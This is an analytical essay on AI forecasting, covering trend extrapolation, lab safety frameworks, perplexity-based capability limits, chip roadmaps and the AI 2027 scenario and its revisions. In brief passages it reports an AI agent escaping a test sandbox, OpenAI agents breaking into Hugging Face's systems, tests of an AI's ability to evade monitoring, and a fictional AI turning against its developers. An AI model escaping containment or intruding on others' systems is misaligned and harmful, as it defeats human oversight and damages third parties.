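Some apparent jumps also disappear when researchers give partial credit. But the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as Shah and colleagues concede. For example, an attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to enter a network does not get in. Researchers may also find the smoother measure only after the jump.

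### Smooth in inputs, abrupt in months

DeepMind's assumption places no limit on the speed of progress over time. Shah and colleagues use a simple growth model to show why the two can come apart. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and c a fixed stock of chips. If AI does all the research, the research input is cA, and efficiency grows as

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1.

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. With λ set to 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

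In both cases in the table, the first doubling takes a year. The value 0.83 is an estimate from computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. The value 2 is only an illustration, though median estimates in several other fields were above 1 but not statistically significant.

| Doublings of research input | Month reached if r = 0.83 | Month reached if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 26 | 20 |
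| 3 | 42 | 26 |
| 4 | 60 | 31 |
| 5 | 81 | 34 |
| 6 | 106 | 36 |

Progress can be continuous in both columns, because each doubling of input may bring the same gain in capability. A laboratory that tests its systems after every doubling would then measure six equal gains. In the fast case, a ministry that reviews its AI policy once a year would see one doubling before the first review, another before the second and four more before the third. The model is crude, because it leaves out research that needs large experiments, which makes growth too fast, and holds the number of chips fixed, which makes growth too slow.

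Shah and colleagues accept a significant chance that automated research will produce a large jump in AI capabilities in a short calendar time. They propose having AI do much of the safety work too, so that preparation speeds up along with the danger. That may work inside a laboratory, if people can check what the AI produces. It would help regulators much less, because their consultations, hiring and court cases will take about as long as they do now.

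The assumption is also difficult to test, because "research effort" now includes work by AI agents, which is hard to measure. If a large jump occurred, a defender of continuity could always say that the inputs must have jumped as well.

### Anthropic's three cases

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, Anthropic planned around a different unknown, the difficulty of making advanced AI safe. In the optimistic case, existing techniques are largely sufficient and the chance of catastrophe is small. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence of this and warn the world, so that governments and companies could stop anyone from building such systems.

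Anthropic's approach was closer to scenario planning than DeepMind's, since it chose a portfolio of research that would be useful in more than one case. But Anthropic did not vary the pace of AI in the same way. It thought rapid progress was likely, largely because of scaling trends. A planner can therefore extrapolate one variable and still consider several possibilities for another. The criticism that trend charts fix attention on a single path applies only to the variable on the chart.

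In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its systems' capabilities. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. The revised framework separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends to the industry, and relies more on a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

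The change reduced Anthropic's public commitments for the pessimistic case. A bad result used to trigger a response that the company could carry out alone, but the response now depends partly on its rivals. Anthropic attributed the change to a prediction about competitors, and no capability chart required it.

Faster progress has since made Anthropic's chief executive more cautious. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing the improvement of AI so that work on risks could keep up, partly because progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as still calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants a pause as soon as possible,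 followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long safety research needs, which cannot be determined from a capability trend.

### Turning scores into triggers

Laboratories use trend lines in their safety frameworks, the policies that tie precautions to test results. Shah and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a capability threshold, the point at which misuse of a system could cause severe harm. The laboratory builds tests for that capability and picks a score to represent the threshold. If a system scores below it, the laboratory can argue that the system is unable to do the harm. The laboratory also forecasts when a system will reach the threshold, so that it can have security and other protections ready.

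A warning threshold has to sit below the danger level, and how far below depends on the trend. Anthropic's 2023 policy set its threshold a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) below the danger level. It required tests after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. Shah and colleagues' figures for growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency together imply about an elevenfold increase a year, so the margin was about nine months. If a system reached the threshold just after one test, the next would still leave six months to prepare. At twice the pace, it would leave about six weeks. A big enough jump would use up the whole margin between two tests.

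Trend lines can also help laboratories notice departures from a trend, which is the opposite of what critics fear. Anthropic scores its systems with a version of the index explained in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a methods summary. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that places systems and benchmarks on one scale, so each system doesn't have to take every test. Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of eight of its leading models and found that they rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 was 1 point above, within the margin of error. Without the line, Anthropic would have had no baseline for judging how unusual Mythos was.

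Simpler triggers, such as a fixed compute threshold, can fail without anyone noticing. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is about five times the figure for GPT-4. At the historical growth rate of the largest training runs, a laboratory starting from GPT-4's level in March 2023 would have passed it by mid-2024. Anyone who relied on that trend and set a threshold of 10²⁶ to catch every leading system by 2026 would have missed most of Anthropic's models that year.

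Benchmarks also fail once they saturate. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often do so within two years, after which a better system can no longer score noticeably higher. They suggest triggers closer to real work, such as AI completing multiweek software projects alone or automating more than half of AI research.

None of this helps with a danger that nobody has thought to measure. DeepMind's plan also excludes some dangers, including structural risks, which arise when many people, companies and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. A test of one model is unlikely to detect them. Shah and colleagues rely partly on users to find unnoticed skills, since users between them are likely to discover what a released system can do. This is a sensible check on minor surprises, but it comes too late for a severe one because the system has already been released.

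Laboratories can still respond to an event that no threshold covered. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. A framework limited to scheduled tests would leave out such incidents, which are one of the more useful sources of warning.

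### A limit measured in perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed evolving, industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Under the proposal, published in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, laboratories would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the essay gives no number for this limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

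The suggested measure is perplexity. A language model reads text in units called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 options.

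OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which included the company's own scores. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists these as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki also reports that the decline in scores accelerated steeply in 2026.

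*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as then extrapolating the curve and expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He adds that he does not know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". He was therefore planning for something he could not describe. A scenario team might have found this hard, because its members have to imagine an event before they can write about it. However, the forecast gives little help in choosing a safeguard, which is presumably why he wants laboratories to wait until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI.

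### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which are described in oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Developers can change the measured loss by altering how they train or how they format the evaluation. A cap on loss would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

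The figures that oaoage reports for OpenAI's models support the objection that loss misses much of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Epoch AI also finds that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A planner who tracked only loss would have missed much of that acceleration.

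A laboratory can game a metric without meaning to. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the laboratories would also have to agree on a common text, since each now measures loss on its own code. According to oaoage, only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

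A limit on pretraining could also fail even if everyone obeyed it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that laboratories could spend the pause finding better training methods. When the limit lifted, they might make several years' progress very quickly, causing a jump in the trend that the policy was meant to slow.

Loss does have advantages. Lorica observes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers loss much better than computing power alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from more efficient use of chips. Kaplan's objections apply more to relying on a single measure than to Pachocki's proposal, which asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's alternative, as oaoage describes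 it, is to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using more measures would make dangers harder to miss, but it would also give competitors more to argue about.

### Moore's law and the chip roadmaps

When people plan around a shared trend line, they can change the trend itself. The best-known case is Moore's law, which began as an ordinary trend extrapolation. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he lowered the projected rate to a doubling about every two years.

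Moore's law became a plan because no company could make a new generation of chips alone. A manufacturer needed finer lithography machines, purer materials and new testing equipment at about the same time, and a supplier that was ready three years early would have had no customers. From the early 1990s, the American industry published roadmaps that gave dates for each generation and listed what it would require. The effort became international at the end of the decade and ran until 2016. Suppliers used the forecast to schedule their own work, which helped make it come true. Companies also tried to beat the published dates, so the industry moved them earlier in several editions in the 1990s.

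Nobody can say how fast chips would have improved without the roadmaps, but a forecast clearly could not bring about progress that physical limits prevented. The 2001 roadmap projected that processors would run at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010. Heat held most of them to around 3 or 4, even as the number of transistors kept rising. The roadmaps did handle one kind of surprise well, because their tables marked in red the requirements that no known manufacturing method could meet. AI capability charts usually don't mark which parts of a projection depend on methods nobody has yet found.

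The shared trend also gave companies little reason to invest in unusual chips or in software that split work among many processors, because ordinary processors kept getting faster. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that this delayed neural networks, which needed such hardware. An earlier trend line may therefore have led people to neglect the technology behind today's AI charts.

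Shah and colleagues describe a similar pull towards the current approach in AI. Investors have paid for data centres that suit it, universities have trained people in it, and a switch could leave those assets stranded. As long as the approach keeps working, they expect it to attract the vast majority of research money. This is fair evidence for their view that it will stay dominant, but the expectation also helps to produce the result. However, they note that if training costs keep rising, cheaper alternatives become more attractive.

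The neglect extends to safety work. DeepMind's safety team concentrates on measures that are easy to add to current training methods, because powerful systems may come soon, and leaves slower foundational research out of its plan. The team says it would have to rethink its approach fundamentally if a different kind of AI replaced today's. Planning this way is reasonable for one company, but if every laboratory did it, none would be prepared for such a change.

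OpenAI's proposal would use a shared curve to help competitors stop together, whereas the chip roadmaps helped companies coordinate their progress. Both depend on everyone seeing the same number and expecting the others to act on it. OpenAI argues that without common rules, cautious laboratories will fall behind. A successful limit would make Pachocki's forecast look wrong, because laboratories that heeded the warning about 0.70 might stay above it for years.

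Of the two effects, the neglect of unfashionable approaches is easier to correct. A laboratory can decide on its own to pay a small team to study them, but a slowdown requires coordination with other laboratories. The danger of relying on a shared measure of progress is therefore a good reason to fund some work outside it, but a weaker reason to stop using it.

### What outsiders cannot see

This evidence comes from documents that laboratories chose to publish, and managers may use different plans. DeepMind's assumption of continuity shows how its safety researchers justify their priorities, but not whether the company's budgets follow the same assumption or whether anyone there has rehearsed a response to a sudden jump.

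Outsiders can now see some of the laboratories' internal planning. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals for slowing AI that the industry had discussed, so OpenAI's leaders were comparing options in private. Anthropic's loss chart includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scores well above the company's best public model on the capability index. An official who relies on released systems is therefore working from out-of-date data, whichever curve they fit.

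Outside inspection has so far solved only part of this problem. METR reports that Anthropic's reason for the redactions in the October assessment was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three regular measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The third could be the most useful for judging whether trend extrapolation narrows planning, if its categories were fine enough to show how much computing power goes to safety methods that would still work if the trend broke. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Those evaluators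 could ask whether the company has a plan for a sudden jump in AI progress.

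## AI 2027, a scenario built from trends

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses trends to tell a story, whereas the British government and the laboratories mostly used them to decide how far ahead to prepare. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to an "intelligence explosion" in late 2027, in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes much better than people at every cognitive task. The scenario is both an extrapolation and a vivid narrative, so people can cite it on either side of the debate over whether extrapolation narrows the range of futures strategists consider.

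### Where the date came from

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started again. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and took comments from more than 100 people. The team worked out the figures for computing power early by extrapolating trends, then copied them into the story.

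The 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, the year by which he gave it even odds of arriving. He thought that AI mainly lacked the ability to work through long tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training might provide it. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027. That was more than a year before METR published its time-horizon chart, so the chart can't have been the source of the date. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by the time of publication, but the team kept 2027 because moving the story back a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The team's later work on trend models did help to shorten Lifland's own forecast.

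Lifland also describes a problem much like the one with Kahn's surprise-free projection. A writer who always chooses the likeliest next step will never include a drastic event with a 3% chance each month, even though such an event would probably happen within three years. The team deliberately included some unlikely events, and Lifland thinks it probably should have included more.

The story splits when OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is working against it. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it takes a few months to adopt safer methods, which happen to work. The team also tried to write an ending in which a longer slowdown left more room for error, but dropped it because they couldn't make the international politics realistic. The British exercise also excluded a future because it seemed implausible.

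### From task length to superintelligence

The authors first estimated when AI could replace a company's programmers, and then how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

AI 2027 extends the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate when AI could replace programmers. The current horizon and its past doubling time are measured, but the horizon needed to replace programmers and the shape of the curve are matters of judgment. Lifland says people disagree wildly about the required horizon. He expects each doubling to take less time than the last, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches. He also suspects that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks.

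His original model gave 45% weight to a plain exponential, 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to slower growth. He picked the 10% reduction because it seemed roughly reasonable. The table shows how much these choices matter. It starts from the 110-minute horizon of April 2025 and a first doubling that takes four months, and it assumes steady growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

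| Each doubling compared with the last | 100 hours | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally long | March 2027 | April 2028 | June 2029 | Never |
| 1% shorter | March 2027 | March 2028 | March 2029 | 2058 |
| 10% shorter | October 2026 | May 2027 | September 2027 | August 2028 |

The top two rows are almost impossible to tell apart using past data, though only one reaches infinity. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland replied that this problem is unavoidable until forecasters agree on which trend to extend and what its levels mean.

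The second stage depends even more on judgment and no longer extends any measured trend. For each milestone after automated coding, the team guessed how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI's help, then divided by how much AI would speed up the research. In Lifland's illustration, three years of human work at five times the speed takes about seven months. Six years of work at three times the speed would take two years. The team used surveys for the speed-up, but Lifland considers the estimates of human time the weakest part of the method.

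### A curve that ignores its starting point

In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a detailed technical critique that objected, among other things, to the accelerating curve. In the bottom row of the table, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months. That total doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so the horizon would become infinite in August 2028 even if AI in April 2025 could manage only one-second tasks. A defender could fairly reply that nobody would choose a 10% reduction for such weak systems, but that means the date comes largely from the choice of 10%.

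Titotal also showed that a graph the team had circulated did not match a typical run of its model, and that two parts of the forecast implied inconsistent rates of progress. The team accepted both points and dropped one of its arguments for the accelerating curve, but it rejected titotal's broader view that such models have little value.

A more serious error exaggerated the effect of AI on research. In the model, if AI made researchers twice as fast, software also improved twice as fast, even though ideas become harder to find as research advances. Correcting this pushed back the forecast date for automated coding.

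The errors are a good reason to distrust the model's precise dates. They were found because AI 2027 was published with enough detail for an outsider to check, which the British office did not provide for the dates in its scenarios.

### Later, then much sooner

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past medians for AGI from both authors.

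| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts then moved closer to the present again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, chiefly the two judgments in the table of curves (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, but their dates barely changed.

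The sharp change came on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

Their main evidence was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

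If METR is right, then a group known for aggressive forecasts gave too little weight to fast progress. But METR's estimate could be as low as 1.3. The 1.7 figure is about 2^0.8, and the same calculation with 1.3 gives 1.2, which was much more likely under the model.

The team checked its new date with several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in research skill gave the third quarter of 2027, and extending reported gains in productivity gave mid-2028. The project's full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Several of these methods use Anthropic's own figures or METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many other people reconsidered their timelines after the same report, so planners should be wary of treating that as independent agreement.

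Anchoring could have kept the authors' medians near 2027 or made their revisions too small. The medians clearly moved, since by January 2026 Kokotajlo's was more than three years later than it had been a year before. Whether the revisions were too small is harder to judge. A forecaster who adjusts too little will have to adjust again in the same direction, and from February 2025 Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later four times in a row and then earlier three times in a row. If each move were equally likely to go either way, seven moves would change direction at most once about one time in nine, so this is at best weak evidence of anchoring, and the milestones being forecast also changed along the way.

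### What readers took from the title

Readers seem to have treated 2027 as a firmer forecast than the authors did. "AI 2027" uses the year its authors considered most likely, which can be much earlier than the median. For example, if AGI has an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2030.

This distinction rarely reached the public. One headline for Douthat's (2025) *New York Times* interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The AI Futures Project complains that later articles, including one in *The Guardian*, compared its old most likely year with its new medians, which made the delay look larger than it was. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the scenario saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive.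 Replying to a reader on the project's blog, Kokotajlo called it uncharitable to imply that he had told everyone there was a year or two left.

One vivid story could therefore plausibly displace others. Someone who remembers only the year and the deaths has learned about one future, and experiments suggest that added detail can make an event seem more probable. The authors never thought the details likely. Lifland recalls giving a probability of about 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story, so the whole story had to be even less likely.

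The AI 2027 team replies that its scenario depicts "one of many possible futures", and that concrete detail lets others say exactly where they disagree. The team invited rival scenarios and planned to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. Lifland was disappointed that few of the submissions were of high quality, given how much attention AI 2027 had received.

That could be a sign of displacement, but AI 2027 took a team more than a year, and few volunteers have that much time. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations wrote five scenarios with two endings each, including some plateaus, and varied whether one actor or many controlled AI. But their content cutoff was April 2025, the month AI 2027 appeared, so their work doesn't show what planners do after reading it. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, by Steven Veld, is a better candidate for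 showing that. AI Futures Project published it on its blog in January 2026. It considers competition among AIs, whereas AI 2027 concentrated on one leading company.

### A vice president and a Senate hearing

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027. When an interviewer asked him about a pause in AI development, Vance did not rule one out, but worried that China would not join. Defenders of the scenario see it as an achievement that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. But his objection was the usual one, and no American policy can be traced to his reading.

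Kokotajlo also told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Six weeks later he thought it would probably happen in 2027. Senators who planned around the September figure would have allowed too much time, by his later judgment.

Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the hearing was mostly about an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage that their systems cause. Such a rule would be useful whether AI progress is fast or slow, so a senator could support it without a forecast. Senators were split over whether slowing AI development would give China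 the lead.

This is evidence that officials paid attention to the scenario, but not that they prepared for it. Officials are not the AI Futures Project's main audience either. Kokotajlo ranks reaching powerful groups "maybe third", after getting the ideas right and explaining them to a wide audience.

### The forecast of 2021

Kokotajlo thinks people more often extend trends too cautiously than too far. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he concedes that some people, including Anthropic's chief executive, expected AGI too soon, but he thinks they are clearly outnumbered by those who dismissed it as science fiction for years.

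Kokotajlo also argues that sceptics extrapolate, but from a different trend. An economist who says that growth can't exceed 10% a year is extending recent growth rates. He looks at the longer record, in which the growth rate itself has risen, and sees room for much faster growth. The interviewer, Clara Collier, replied that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they wouldn't live through an industrial revolution.

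Collier's point is a good reason to start out sceptical of forecasts like these, but not to ignore evidence that this case is different. Kokotajlo's tally also has a weakness, because it covers one technology over a decade in which that technology's main trends held. The chip industry's 2001 roadmap erred in the opposite direction when it projected 11-gigahertz processors.

The strongest evidence for his approach is "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story that he published in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then teams of AI agents. He also expected revenue to cover training runs of more than $100 million by 2023, and AI assistants to become important in 2026. All of this happened roughly on schedule. Part of his method was to extend published work on the growth of AI models. This led him to consider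 a future that most people at the time did not, which is what defenders say extrapolation does.

He also made technical mistakes. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research. He underestimated adoption, expecting hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, when there are already more than a billion.

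His political and cultural forecasts did worse. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, chatbots that changed people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological systems. He was extrapolating here too, from technology companies that in 2021 seemed to lean left and moderate speech accordingly. He assumed AI would strengthen this tendency and conservatives would build their own internet. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter and other companies moved towards neutrality or Donald Trump. One of his political forecasts did hold up. He predicted a fight over chip exports to China, though it came in 2022 rather than 2024.

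Kokotajlo was grading his own essay, and he admits that some of his predictions were too vague to score properly. He is also unsure how much AI propaganda there is, because bot farm operators don't publish their results. But the contrast between the technical and political forecasts is large enough that it would probably remain under stricter grading.

### Questions without a line to extend

In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (December 1, 2026), Nardo argues that this contrast is increasingly important. In Nardo's view, forecasters had "alpha", investors' slang for an edge over the market, because they took straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. But Nardo expects politics, the economy and culture to increasingly determine how AI develops, and forecasters have a worse record in those areas. For example, AI 2027 had China centralising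 its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

Nardo lists questions that no one can answer from such a chart, including whether the United States and China will negotiate, who shapes Trump's views on AI, and whether job losses will cause a populist backlash. This seems right, even though some of these questions involve things people measure. Pollsters can chart the share of voters who want AI to slow down, but no one can tell from that chart when a legislature will act.

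Nardo is less convincing in treating AI 2027's lower precision, such as its broad probabilities and two endings, as another sign that forecasters are getting worse at predicting AI. They may have become more honest about their uncertainty. Kokotajlo also points out that AI 2027 covers fewer years than the 2021 essay but more technological change.

The AI Futures Project treats the political response as an input from outside its model, so its November forecast holds only if nobody slows development substantially. Readers easily forget such conditions, and someone who remembers only "2027" may conclude that the forecasters considered a slowdown and found it unlikely, when they had not modeled its likelihood. A trend forecast can thus narrow the range of futures that strategists consider, even if the forecasters state the condition clearly.

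### AI 2040

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next large scenario, from July 2026, recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a political decision that the project's models leave out. Axios describes the main measures as slower research, more openness from AI laboratories, and power spread across more companies and countries.

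This is close to the ending that the team couldn't write for AI 2027. The governments in the new scenario act as its authors hope they will, so the team no longer had to show that such cooperation was likely. Lifland says that writing a scenario forced them to work out what the rules would have to be and how each side would respond. The new scenario gives planners the kind of political decision that both British sets left out.

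The new scenario still takes its timing from the old kind of forecast. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action. Four months after publication, its authors saw a substantial chance that AI would surpass top experts before 2028. Governments that wanted to follow the plan would probably have to start much earlier than the dates it gives.

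## How AI forecasts of 2025 and 2026 compared with events

The AI Futures Project expected faster progress than almost anyone, and in November 2026 it still had to move its forecast dates earlier. Most other forecasters needed larger revisions. Whether they erred by trusting trend lines or by doubting them is directly relevant to the dispute over the charts.

### 421 forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the year. Epoch AI reviewed the results in early 2026. The 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, so they don't represent experts or the public. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead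 to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and some of the starting scores rose sharply.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
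| SWE-bench Verified (fixes to real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |

On RE-Bench, the code a system starts with scores 0 and human experts score 1. Forecasting no change in any score would have been worse on all five benchmarks, and much worse on most.

The near-perfect FrontierMath median of 40% overstates how accurate the forecasters were, because it combines two groups that erred in opposite directions. Epoch AI found that forecasts made before o3 were about 30% too low, while those made afterwards were about 10% too high. The OSWorld comparison is also rough, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

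The group's worst miss on a benchmark was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI guessed at two causes from the explanations that a few dozen respondents had given. Some had argued that the tasks were hard without extending the benchmark's existing trend. Others had wrongly expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores, because a system that does well at hacking competitions would attract scrutiny.

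Respondents also overestimated progress once, on SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that scores rise quickly when a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve, and that laboratories were working hard on this one. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound, and it can't fully explain why scores stopped near 81%.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmark results slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

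### Revenue, biology and public concern

The respondents did worse when they had less data to extend. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, while Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Better data would have helped, but many respondents assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

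The forecasters made the opposite mistake about public opinion, predicting too much change. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. The actual share rose from roughly 0.4% to about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate.

The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Such forecasts are often scored by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, with an event that happened counted as 1. The average here is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much about skill. On the biological question, many respondents doubted that AI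 would invent new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they missed that it could give beginners meaningful help with known ones.

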